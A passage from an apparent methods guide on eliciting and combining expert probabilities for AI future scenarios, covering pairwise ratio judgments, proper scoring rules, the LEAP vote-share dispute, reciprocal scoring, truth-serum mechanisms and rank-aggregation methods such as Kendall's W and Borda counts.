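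Comparing every pair also produces more answers than there are unknown probabilities. Five scenarios have ten pairs but only four unknowns, since the fifth probability is whatever remains. The extra answers reveal inconsistencies and let random errors partly cancel out.

Comparing scenarios in pairs takes more time because a list of n scenarios has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten scenarios need 45 comparisons. An organizer can leave some out as long as the rest still connect every scenario to every other, directly or through other scenarios. *Geometric mean-based pairwise comparison method with the reference values* (2026) shows how to treat an incomplete set as an ordinary regression problem, with inconsistency as statistical error. But with only n − 1 comparisons, the fewest that can connect all the scenarios, the organizer can't detect inconsistency because no answer can be checked against the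 others.

*Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) questions whether comparisons are easier to get right. It points out that people's comparisons of likelihood also routinely break basic rules, as they did with Linda the bank teller. It suggests that comparisons may look dependable mainly because a small change in someone's beliefs seldom changes which of two events seems likelier. That stability helps people choose the likelier scenario but not estimate how much likelier it is, because that estimate is a number and can shift like any other.

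### What the experiments found

In the first of Por and Budescu's two studies, people judged the probabilities of joint events, such as a sunny day on which the stock market also rises, both directly and by comparing two at a time. In the second, people first learned how often invented joint events occurred, then estimated their probabilities by both methods. Comparing events in pairs (the ratio method) was significantly more accurate in both studies. Testing joint events makes the result more relevant to AI, since a scenario is also a set of things that have to happen together. However, people could learn or look up the frequencies of these events, which they can't do for Singularia.

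The method may help most with people who are uncomfortable with numbers. Por's (2013) doctoral dissertation, *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events*, reported four studies and found that less numerate people were more accurate when they compared events in pairs than when they estimated probabilities directly. In one of the studies, more people revisited their answers when giving direct estimates than when comparing pairs, but this didn't make their estimates more accurate. Fan (2019), in *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, ran two experiments in which people judged how likely a quantity was to fall in various ranges. Pairwise ratio judgments were again more accurate than direct estimates, and they depended less on how Fan divided the ranges.

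Part of this advantage may have little to do with pairs. Ratio answers always produce coherent probabilities, but direct answers often don't, so a fair test should first repair the direct ones. Suppose someone gives three scenarios 60%, 50% and 20%, a total of 130%. The nearest coherent set, measured by the squared changes, is 50%, 40% and 10%, which takes ten points off each. Fan, Budescu and colleagues studied such repairs in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019), using both forecasts and events with known probabilities, and found that they improved accuracy in every case. An organizer who already has percentages can therefore get some of the benefit without asking anyone to compare pairs.

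The same experiment tested whether more coherent respondents should count more in the group's average. One formula ranks people by coherence and gives them weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If the three members of a panel, from most to least coherent, put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% and 40%, the plain average is 23% and the weighted average is 18%. Such weighting can improve accuracy, but the gain varied with the formula and the method of asking, and it was smaller on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights.

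Collins, Mandel and colleagues found in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that weighting respondents by coherence helps less when the format makes coherence trivial. Forms that force percentages to total 100% have this problem, since everyone then looks equally coherent on that test. With pairs, the organizer can still use S² to tell careful respondents from careless ones.

Fan, Budescu and colleagues found about as much overconfidence in the ratio judgments of pairs as in the direct judgments. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computerized tool that uses relative judgments differently, building a range from a person's choices instead of asking for values. In four experiments against eight direct methods, the tool greatly reduced overconfidence and gave more accurate best guesses. However, it estimates quantities, so it would need adapting to work with a list of scenarios.

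Much of the evidence for the ratio method comes from one group of researchers around Budescu at Fordham University. Their results agree with one another, but they would be more convincing if a group with no stake in the method had repeated them.

### Climate experts and the emissions of 2100

Ho and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried the method before with experts judging their own subject. They ran three studies with people who develop or use long-term emissions scenarios.

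For the first, they recruited 44 participants at a workshop in Venice in 2016. About two thirds of those who gave details had worked on the modelling behind the standard set of scenarios, and their average experience was 11 years. They were asked how much carbon dioxide the world would emit in 2100 if current trends continued and climate policy stayed mild at best. One group saw six ranges of equal width, another saw narrower ranges in the middle, and another saw narrower ranges at the ends.

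Each expert compared all 15 pairs of ranges by moving a marker along a line. The lengths of line on either side of the marker gave the ratio, so a marker three quarters of the way along meant 3 to 1. A computer then used these ratios to draw a probability curve, which the expert could change by hand. Ho and colleagues dropped six experts whose answers were unusually inconsistent and analysed the other 38.

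The typical expert's median was 54 billion tonnes a year, meaning emissions were equally likely to be above or below that level. The middle half of the experts' medians spanned 37 billion tonnes. Just over half of the experts changed their computer-drawn curve, and the median change was only one percentage point. This suggests that the curves fit the experts' views, although tired volunteers at a conference might also approve a curve without studying it closely.

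How the researchers divided the range made no statistically significant difference to the medians, and they concluded that the method is insensitive to the division. If so, it avoids partition dependence, the pull towards equal shares that affects direct estimates. But the test was weak. Each group had only about 13 people, and the experts' medians across all three studies had a standard deviation of 28.5 billion tonnes. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a test with groups of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 32 billion tonnes or more, which is over half the typical estimate. No group gave direct percentages for comparison. Fan's experiments are better evidence because they did compare the two methods, and they found only that ratio judgments were less sensitive to the division than direct estimates.

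The other two studies asked about emissions both with current policies and with the policies agreed in Paris in 2015.

| Study | Experts analysed | Median, current policies | Median, Paris policies | Experts with a lower median under Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (2016) | 10 | 71 | 57 | 7 of 10 |
| Third (2017) | 18 | 63 or 68 | 48 or 46 | 16 of 18 |

The medians are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and the article gives two slightly different sets for the third study. The answers moved in the expected direction, so the method can detect a change in the question. For the third study, the researchers also removed a graph of the standard scenarios that earlier participants had seen while answering. The estimates for current policies did not differ significantly from the earlier ones, which suggests that the graph had not influenced people's answers, though the groups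 were again small.

Ho and colleagues then compared the experts with six computer models of the economy and the climate. The models' median was 87 billion tonnes, against 58 billion for the 66 experts in all three studies, and one model's median was higher than every expert's. The models' ranges were also wider, although that difference wasn't quite significant. The researchers offer two explanations: experts in one field read the same papers and may share blind spots, or the modelling exercise may have made its ranges too wide by treating population growth and economic growth as unrelated.

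The study shows that busy specialists can use the method and mostly find it easy, but it can't show whether their probabilities were accurate. Nobody knows yet whether the experts or the models were closer, and the estimates for current policies may never be testable, because governments may change those policies long before 2100.

Some of the experts wouldn't take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios at all. Replacing percentages with a sliding marker doesn't address that objection, since the marker still produces percentages.

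### Very unlikely scenarios

Ratios are hardest to judge when one scenario is far less likely than another. Piotr, from the previous section, gives Futurama 60% and Paperclipalypse 0.2%, a ratio of 300 to 1. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 300 to 1 and 100 to 1, and the form may not let them express it.

Thomas Saaty, who developed the analytic hierarchy process, recommended a scale that stops at 9. Suppose Piotr answers 9 wherever his true ratio is higher and gives the exact ratio everywhere else. The calculation then puts human extinction at 2.1%, about ten times what he believes. This is closer to his belief than the surrogate probabilities computed from his order alone, which put it at 4% or more, but it would still badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how seriously he takes the risk.

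A sliding marker allows larger ratios, but it becomes very sensitive near the ends. On a line of 100 units, a marker at 99 means 99 to 1 and a marker at 98 means 49 to 1, so a slip of one unit roughly halves the ratio. No finite ratio can express a probability of zero, so even a scenario that someone considers impossible gets a small share.

Risk analysts nevertheless use paired comparisons for rare events, partly because direct questions are no easier. Van Dorp notes in teaching slides that people aren't born with a feel for probabilities of one in a million. Analysts commonly include an event whose probability is already known, or at least easier to assess. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) does this for failures in a technical system. Experts choose among nine verbal comparisons, geometric means turn their choices into weights, and a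 "cornerstone" event ties the weights to actual probabilities. For Paperclipalypse, the runs of coin tosses suggested earlier could serve as the cornerstone events.

Comparing scenarios in pairs also doesn't reduce people's tendency to overestimate the probability of a vivid story. The climate experts didn't face that problem because they compared ranges of a single quantity instead of stories.

### Why AI surveys haven't used it

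No known large published survey of AI scenarios has used paired ratios. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts directly estimated the probability of various levels of harm from each risk over five years. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 120 AI experts and 400 American voters judged the likelihood and impact of 18 scenarios, from biased algorithms to human extinction.

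Comparing those 18 scenarios in pairs would take 153 questions. Several of the harms could happen together, so their probabilities needn't add up to 100%, and without a cornerstone event the last step of the calculation couldn't turn the answers into probabilities. The method suits a short list of scenarios that exclude one another, such as a tightened version of the five worlds with a catch-all. Those six scenarios would take 15 comparisons, as many as the climate experts managed.

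## How can answers be scored when the outcome is distant or disputed?

Respondents have little reason to think hard or answer honestly if nothing depends on their answers. Forecasting tournaments address this with a *scoring rule*, a formula that grades each forecast against what happened. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something they don't believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always worsens their expected score.

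Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose an organizer pays each respondent a dollar multiplied by the probability they gave to the scenario that came true. Hanna, from the section on orders of likelihood, gives Futurama 40%, AI-Dystopia 30%, AI-Fizzle 15%, Singularia 10% and Paperclipalypse 5%. If she reports these figures, she can expect 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 29 cents. If she claims to be certain of Futurama, she has a 40% chance of a whole dollar, so exaggerating raises her expected payment to 40 cents.

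### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Two strictly proper rules are in common use. The *Brier score*, or quadratic score, adds up the squared errors across the list:

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²

Here pⱼ is the stated probability of scenario j, and oⱼ is 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong scenario. If AI-Dystopia happens, Hanna gets 0.4² + (0.3 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.1² + 0.05², or about 0.69.

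The *logarithmic score* uses only pᵢ, the probability given to the scenario that happened. Written as a penalty, where lower is better, it is −ln pᵢ. Hanna gave that scenario 30%, so she gets −ln 0.3, or 1.20. These are her scores for each possible outcome, next to those of Piotr, who ranks the scenarios in the same order but gives them 60%, 25%, 10%, 4.8% and 0.2%.

| What happens | Hanna, Brier | Piotr, Brier | Hanna, logarithmic | Piotr, logarithmic |
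|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| AI-Dystopia | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| AI-Fizzle | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| Singularia | 1.09 | 1.34 | 2.30 | 3.04 |
| Paperclipalypse | 1.19 | 1.43 | 3.00 | 6.21 |

A little algebra shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. If someone believes the probabilities p but reports q, their expected score is

(1 − Σ pⱼ²) + Σ (qⱼ − pⱼ)²

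The first part doesn't depend on the report. The second part is the sum of the squared changes, which is zero only if the report matches the belief. Hanna expects a score of about 0.72 if she is honest and 1.2 if she claims to be certain of Futurama.

The two rules can rank forecasters differently. Suppose AI-Fizzle happens. One forecaster gave it 22% and Futurama 78%, while another gave all five scenarios 20%. The logarithmic rule ranks the first forecaster higher, because they gave the true scenario slightly more. The Brier score ranks the second higher by a wide margin (0.80 against 1.22, where lower is better), because it also penalizes putting a high probability on one wrong scenario. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, noted that forecasters had little guidance on which rule to choose.

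For AI scenarios, the logarithmic rule has the advantage of being more sensitive than the Brier score to misstated small probabilities. Suppose Hanna lowers her probability for Paperclipalypse from 5% to 0.2% to avoid sounding alarmist, and adds the difference to Futurama. Her expected Brier score gets worse by less than 1%, which gives her little reason to report the 5%, while her expected logarithmic penalty rises by about 8%. However, the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to a scenario that then happens, so organizers usually need to set a minimum probability.

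### When a near miss should cost less

Neither rule accounts for how close the scenarios are to one another. Suppose a survey asks whether AI progress will be slow, moderate or rapid, and progress turns out to be rapid. One forecaster gave 10% to slow, 70% to moderate and 20% to rapid. Another gave 70% to slow, 10% to moderate and 20% to rapid. They get the same Brier and logarithmic scores, although the first was closer to the truth.

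The *ranked probability score* fixes this by scoring cumulative probabilities. It treats the forecast as answers to two yes-or-no questions: whether progress will be slow, and whether it will be moderate or slower. The first forecaster gave these 10% and 80%. Both answers turned out to be no, so the score is 0.1² + 0.8², or 0.65. The second gave them 70% and 80% and scores 0.7² + 0.8², or 1.13. The rule is proper because it adds squared errors on separate questions, and an honest answer is best for each. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a continuous version for quantities such as temperature, which would also suit a forecast of the year in which something happens.

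This score only works for scenarios that lie on a single scale, and the five worlds don't. Paperclipalypse is close to Singularia in how powerful the AIs are, but at the opposite end in how well people fare.

### Paying for an honest order

An organizer can also reward a ranking without asking for percentages. The simplest scheme pays according to the place in which the respondent put the scenario that came true, for example $50 for first place, $40 for second, $30 for third, $20 for fourth and $10 for fifth. Hanna's honest order has an expected payment of

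0.4 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = $39

If she swaps Futurama and AI-Dystopia, she expects $38. Whenever a less likely scenario stands directly above a more likely one, swapping them raises the expected payment by the difference in probability times the difference in pay. She can keep swapping until the list runs from most to least likely in her view, so no other order has a higher expected payment. Mathematicians call this the *rearrangement inequality*. If you pair up two lists of numbers, multiply each pair and add the products, the total is largest when both lists are sorted in the same direction.

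Any decreasing payments will work, so the organizer can decide which mistakes should cost most. If the order of the last two scenarios matters most, the gap between the last two payments should be large. But Hanna and Piotr get the same payment whatever happens, because they ranked the scenarios in the same order.

*Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (Lambert and Shoham, 2009) gives general conditions under which payments can make people answer truthfully. In this framework, ranking five scenarios is a multiple-choice question with 120 possible answers. Each answer fixes a payment for every outcome, and people pick the answer with the highest expected payment.

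Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, describe the resulting condition geometrically. Each set of probabilities is a point in space, and points for which the same answer is correct belong to the same group. Truthful payments exist if and only if these groups form a *power diagram*. In a power diagram, we can give each answer a location and a handicap so that the correct answer for any belief is the one whose squared distance from that belief, minus its handicap, is smallest.

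Orders meet this condition without any handicaps. The payments above are in the ratio 5 : 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, the same as the points in the rank sum formula for surrogate probabilities. Hanna's honest answer is the order whose rank sum probabilities are closest to her own.

Some natural questions fail the condition. Suppose an organizer asks whether respondents consider any one scenario more likely than all the others together, and allows only "yes" or "no". People who are certain of Futurama, AI-Dystopia or AI-Fizzle should all say yes. If "yes" pays best for each of them, it also pays best for someone who gives each of the three scenarios a third, because that person's expected payment for either answer is the average of theirs. But that person should say no. The organizer can solve the problem by asking people to name the scenario, then paying a dollar if the named scenario happens, or 50 cents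 in any event to those who answer "none".

Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia explain in *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* that, for a single yes-or-no event, each option must cover an unbroken range of probabilities. "Low", "medium" and "high" can work, but "near 50%" and "far from 50%" can't, because "far from 50%" includes both low and high probabilities.

### How little one outcome shows

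A proper scoring rule gives people a reason to be honest, but one score is very weak evidence of their skill. If Hanna's percentages are right, Piotr still gets the better score 40% of the time, whenever Futurama happens. If Piotr's are right, Hanna also gets the better score 40% of the time, whenever anything else happens. If Futurama happens, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should give only a 60% chance that Piotr's percentages were right.

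Even a hundred outcomes may be too few to identify the best forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of about that length with many contestants. A more accurate forecaster usually beat a less accurate one head to head. But when the contestants included some very accurate forecasters, the overall winner was often not among the most accurate.

Giving a prize only for the best score also encourages forecasters to misreport their probabilities. Suppose Hanna knows that her only rival will report the same percentages as hers. If she cuts Futurama from 40% to 35% and raises the others in proportion, she loses if Futurama happens but wins outright otherwise, which gives her a 60% chance of the prize. Organizers should therefore pay forecasters according to their scores rather than their rank.

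### Late payments and disputed outcomes

The first problem in scoring answers about the five worlds is delay. To someone who discounts the future at 5% a year, a $100 prize paid at the start of 2050 is worth about $33 at the end of 2026. The same prize paid in 2150, the horizon of the Manifold market, is worth about 25 cents, and many respondents will not live to collect it.

Extinction makes the problem worse because nobody can collect a payment after Paperclipalypse. Someone who cares only about the money should therefore consider only the other four outcomes. Hanna's best report under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule would then be 0% for Paperclipalypse, with Futurama raised to 42% and the others raised in proportion. Although both rules are formally strictly proper, they would pay her to hide her belief about the scenario that matters most.

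The other problem is that people may disagree about which scenario happened. Intersubjective resolution, the kind of panel verdict that Manifold relies on, can settle such disputes, but it doesn't shorten the wait. It also depends on the panel still existing, its members judging sensibly, and respondents expecting them to. Respondents then forecast the panel's verdict, which may differ from what they think will happen.

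### The LEAP vote-share question

People can easily confuse a predicted vote share with a probability. Panelists on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, predicted what share of a future vote each of its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios would receive. The institute's report presented the average answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics disputed this reporting as well as the content of the scenarios.

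Bouchard objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecast may predict that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, but this doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A pseudonymous writer called titotal then took up the argument and separated three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
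- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked about the share, but a footnote in the report described the question as being about the most common choice, and the main text presented the answers as if LEAP had asked about rapid progress itself.

An example based on titotal's shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose that someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel would mostly choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress really is rapid, and with a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability of a "rapid" verdict is then

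0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

So the person, who gives rapid progress a probability of only 23%, would honestly answer 36% to the question about the most common choice. If the panel had a 10% chance of erring in each direction, the answer would be 28%.

Suppose forecasters are asked what share of a 57-member panel will choose "rapid", and that 49 members would choose it if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. For a forecaster who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. Kahng and colleagues use the standard result that the average minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. The average here is 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or 21.3 panelists, which is 37% of the panel. The median is 13 panelists, or 23% of the panel.

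That 23% matches the person's belief only by coincidence. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 13 panelists whether the person gave rapid progress a 1% or a 49% chance. LEAP used squared error, so the best answer was the average, but a respondent partway through a long survey was unlikely to work this out.

Bouchard illustrated the difficulty by asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since the survey. Nearly all will say yes or nearly all will say no, so someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might answer 100%. Scoring by squared error discourages this, because an answer of 100 has an expected squared error of 4,900, while an answer of 51 has one of 2,499. If the panel will be unanimous and correct, the best predicted share under this rule equals the probability of the event.

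When the panel may be divided or wrong, the expected share is the probability that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid", which may differ from the probability that "rapid" is correct. A person who expects a share of 23% could think there is a 23% chance that every panelist will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that none will, or could be certain that 23% of the panelists will choose it.

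The institute's researchers chose this design because they wanted to check the panel's accuracy and reward good forecasts, which they couldn't do if nobody agreed on the outcome. Connacher Murphy, a researcher there, defended the question as a form of intersubjective resolution. His colleague Ezra Karger gave the example of a stubborn panelist who will call any future "rapid". Asking this panelist what their peers will say is more useful than asking for their own verdict.

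The reply was that a single answer mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress has an even chance, or that the panelists will choose at random. This objection seems right, but the question could still be one of several. A better survey would ask for the respondent's own probability first and then for a prediction about the panel, and LEAP could score that prediction later.

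By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't show which question people thought they were answering. The description of the scenarios was three and a half pages long, with no reminder of the question at the end, and at least one respondent with a strong forecasting record later said he had misread the question. If many others did too, the original wording may have been closer to what they meant.

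The error affected one of 18 questions, and Karger argued that it did not change the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. But that question came closest to covering how far AI would progress overall, and the institute had quoted its result when announcing the survey.

### Predicting other forecasters

A panel convened at the horizon can settle disputes about the outcome, but forecasters would have to wait until then to be paid. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to pay them now. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If you expect the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly, your best guess at its answer should be your own best estimate.

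Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and who get a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each case is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their answer alone.

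The lazy answers stop being equilibria if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work and expects anyone else who does it to reach the same answer. But careful people often disagree about AI, so the second assumption is hard to defend.

The method can also reward people for repeating a consensus they think is wrong. Suppose Hanna puts extinction at 5% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. The prize alone would lead her to say 1%. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters also care about being right. If she gives the two motives equal weight, and the penalty is the square of her answer's distance from each figure, she will say 3%. A larger prize would move her closer to 1%. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records have less reason to suspect one another of bias, but a strong record on short-term questions doesn't remove that suspicion about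 forecasts for 2050.

Private information creates a similar problem, because people have little reason to use a fact that the other team doesn't know. Larger teams help. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organizers can discourage collusion and laziness by keeping team membership secret and having outside judges assess people's reasoning.

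In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on ten questions about events less than four weeks away, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They recruited people online, randomly assigned them to three groups, and analysed forecasts from 1,284 of them. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The third group was only entered in a lottery.

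| Group | Median error for best guesses | Median error for full ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The researchers standardized the errors against the lottery group, and lower numbers are better. The group that predicted the superforecasters' answers made best guesses as accurate as those of the group that predicted the events, but its full ranges were slightly less accurate. Both groups were more accurate than the one with no incentive to be accurate.

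This is good evidence that people will work to predict a trusted panel. It doesn't show that the method would work for AI scenarios decades away. The superforecasters in the experiment were more accurate than the other groups on the same short-term questions, but nobody has shown that any panel is accurate about 2050. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the approach for long-range scenarios in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, but acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to a planning horizon of one to five years.

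### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, offers a way to reward people who hold minority views. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question, such as which scenario is likeliest, and predict what share of the others will choose each answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

Score for an answer = ln (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

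The average is a geometric mean, and respondents get a separate score for the accuracy of their predictions. If 30% of a panel choose AI-Dystopia and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who chose it gets ln(30/20), or 0.41. If 50% choose Futurama and the average prediction was 60%, everyone who chose it gets ln(50/60), or −0.18, even though Futurama is the most popular answer.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Omar, who thinks AI-Dystopia is the most likely scenario, will probably expect more people to share this view than someone who chose Futurama would. Psychologists have often found this pattern in surveys, and call it the *false consensus effect*. It needn't be a mistake, since a person's own opinion is some evidence about the group. Omar therefore expects the panel to underestimate how common his answer is, so he can expect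 the best score by giving it honestly.

Prelec (2019), in *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, lists the assumptions behind such methods. Respondents must update their beliefs by the rules of probability, start from the same background beliefs about how opinions are distributed, and care only about their score. An AI executive who wants to reassure regulators, or a campaigner who wants to alarm them, violates the last assumption. The original method also needs a very large sample.

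*Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) shows that the scores can also measure expertise, because in theory they rank people by the probability each gives to the true state of the world. But in the paper's model, the state of the world determines how opinions are distributed in the population. If everyone's evidence about AI is misleading, the distribution of opinions will be too, and the scores can't correct it.

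### Choice-matching

The formula for the truth serum is hard to explain, and some experimenters have simply told respondents that honesty is in their interest. In *Honesty via Choice-Matching*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues describe a simpler alternative that also works with smaller samples. People again answer a multiple-choice question and predict how the others will answer. Each person's payment is a weighted average of their own prediction score and the average prediction score of the other people who chose the same answer.

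Suppose a panel is asked whether a great change from AI would more likely be good or bad for people. Omar thinks it would more likely be bad, and expects the panel to split 50–50. He expects others who answer "bad" to predict the same split, and those who answer "good" to predict 65% good and 35% bad. Under a quadratic score, he therefore expects the "good" group's predictions to score 0.045 (0.15² + 0.15²) lower than the "bad" group's. If the two parts of the payment have equal weight, answering "good" would lower his expected payment by half that amount, so he does best by answering "bad", which is what he believes.

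This works if people's predictions are similar when they give the same answer and different when they don't. It can fail if one group seems better informed about opinion in general. In a survey that asked about occupation, for example, someone might pretend to be a labour economist because labour economists know how common each job is. In an AI survey, a respondent might choose the answer popular among AI researchers, expecting those researchers to predict the panel's answers best.

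Choice-matching is also hard to use with the five worlds because a respondent earns nothing unless every option has been chosen by at least one other person, and few people would probably pick Paperclipalypse or "none of these" as the most likely future. Asking respondents to rank all five worlds would make this much worse, since the panel would have to produce all 120 possible rankings before anyone got paid. An organizer could use the method for a question with two or three popular answers, but would need another way to reward the rest of the ranking.

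## How can the answers of many people be compared and combined?

Once a panel has ranked the scenarios, the organizer will want to know how far its members agree. The usual measure for two orders is *Kendall's tau*, which the British statistician Maurice Kendall proposed in 1938. You take every pair of scenarios and check whether the two people put them the same way round:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ number of pairs

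Tau ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly opposite ones. In the earlier example, leaving out the catch-all, Omar reverses Nadia's first two scenarios and also her last two. Five scenarios make ten pairs, and Nadia and Omar agree on the order of eight and disagree on two, so their tau is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6.

For a larger group there is *Kendall's coefficient of concordance*, or W. Suppose a third colleague, Lena, puts AI-Fizzle at the top and otherwise agrees with Nadia. Their ranks are:

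| Scenario | Nadia | Omar | Lena | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futurama | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| AI-Dystopia | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| AI-Fizzle | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Singularia | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Paperclipalypse | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

If people agree, the totals will be far apart, and if they don't, the totals will bunch around the average, which is 9 here. With m people, n scenarios, and S for the sum of the squared differences from the average total,

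W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here S is 16 + 9 + 4 + 16 + 25, or 70, and W is 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. The three differ about the top of the list but agree that the two strangest futures belong at the bottom.

A low W can have different causes. It will be close to 0 if a large panel ranks the scenarios at random, and exactly 0 if half the panel ranks them in one order and the other half in the reverse order. Calculating tau for each pair of people distinguishes these cases, because in the second case every tau is either 1 or −1.

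A simple measure for comparing the percentages themselves is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's percentages. It equals the largest gap between their probabilities for any scenario or combination of scenarios. Hanna and Piotr are 20 points apart despite a tau of 1, while the earlier pair, who gave nearly equal percentages in opposite orders, are only 3 points apart despite a tau of −1. The distance also has a limitation, because the gap between Hanna's 5% for extinction and Piotr's 0.2% adds little to it, even though her figure is 25 times his.

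### When the majority goes round in circles

The obvious way to combine several orders is to let the majority decide each pair. This can fail with only three people and three scenarios:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second person | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Third person | 30% | 10% | 60% |

Two of the three people consider A more likely than B, two consider B more likely than C, and two consider C more likely than A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority comparisons form a cycle, so they don't give a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Medians don't help much either, because the median is 30% for every scenario and the three medians add up to only 90%.

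In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule must always produce a consistent group order, follow the members whenever they are unanimous, and order any two scenarios based only on how the members order those two. With three or more scenarios, the only rule that meets all three conditions is to copy the order of one particular member.

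Practical methods give up the last of those conditions. The *Borda count* gives a scenario n − 1 points for each first place, n − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0. In the cycle above, every scenario gets three points, and a tie seems the right answer. (The Borda order is also the order of the rank totals used for W, and of the averages of the rank sum surrogates described earlier.)

However, adding a scenario to the list can change how the others rank. Suppose three people consider Futurama more likely than AI-Dystopia and two think the opposite. If those are the only options, Futurama wins by three points to two. The organizer then adds Paperclipalypse, which the first three people put last and the other two put between AI-Dystopia and Futurama. Futurama now gets 6 points, AI-Dystopia 7 and Paperclipalypse 2. AI-Dystopia leads, although nobody has changed their mind about the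 original two.

The *Plackett–Luce model* takes a statistical approach. It treats each person's order as the result of a series of random draws. Every scenario has a positive strength, w. The first draw fills first place, with chances in proportion to the strengths. The next draw fills second place from the scenarios that remain, and so on. Numbering the scenarios by their places, the probability of a whole order is

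w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₙ) × … × wₙ₋₁/(wₙ₋₁ + wₙ)

If A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 30%. The order C, B, A has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 7.5%. A computer finds the strengths that make the panel's orders most probable. For the cycle, the strengths are equal, as are the Borda scores. The model can also use incomplete answers, such as a respondent's top three.

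The strengths describe how the panel ranks the scenarios, not how probable the scenarios are, even though they can add up to 1. Suppose everyone on a panel gives Futurama 34%, AI-Dystopia 33.5% and AI-Fizzle 32.5%. They all rank the scenarios in the same order, so the best-fitting strength for Futurama approaches 100%, although nobody gives it more than a 34% chance.

### Four ways to pool percentages

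With percentages, the organizer can average. This avoids cycles but can overrule the majority. Suppose two people give A, B and C 40%, 35% and 25%, and a third gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. Two of the three put C last. Here is what four common rules produce:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 25% | 47% |
| Median | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Geometric mean, rescaled to total 100% | 26% | 24% | 50% |
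| Mean, extremised | 25% | 21% | 54% |

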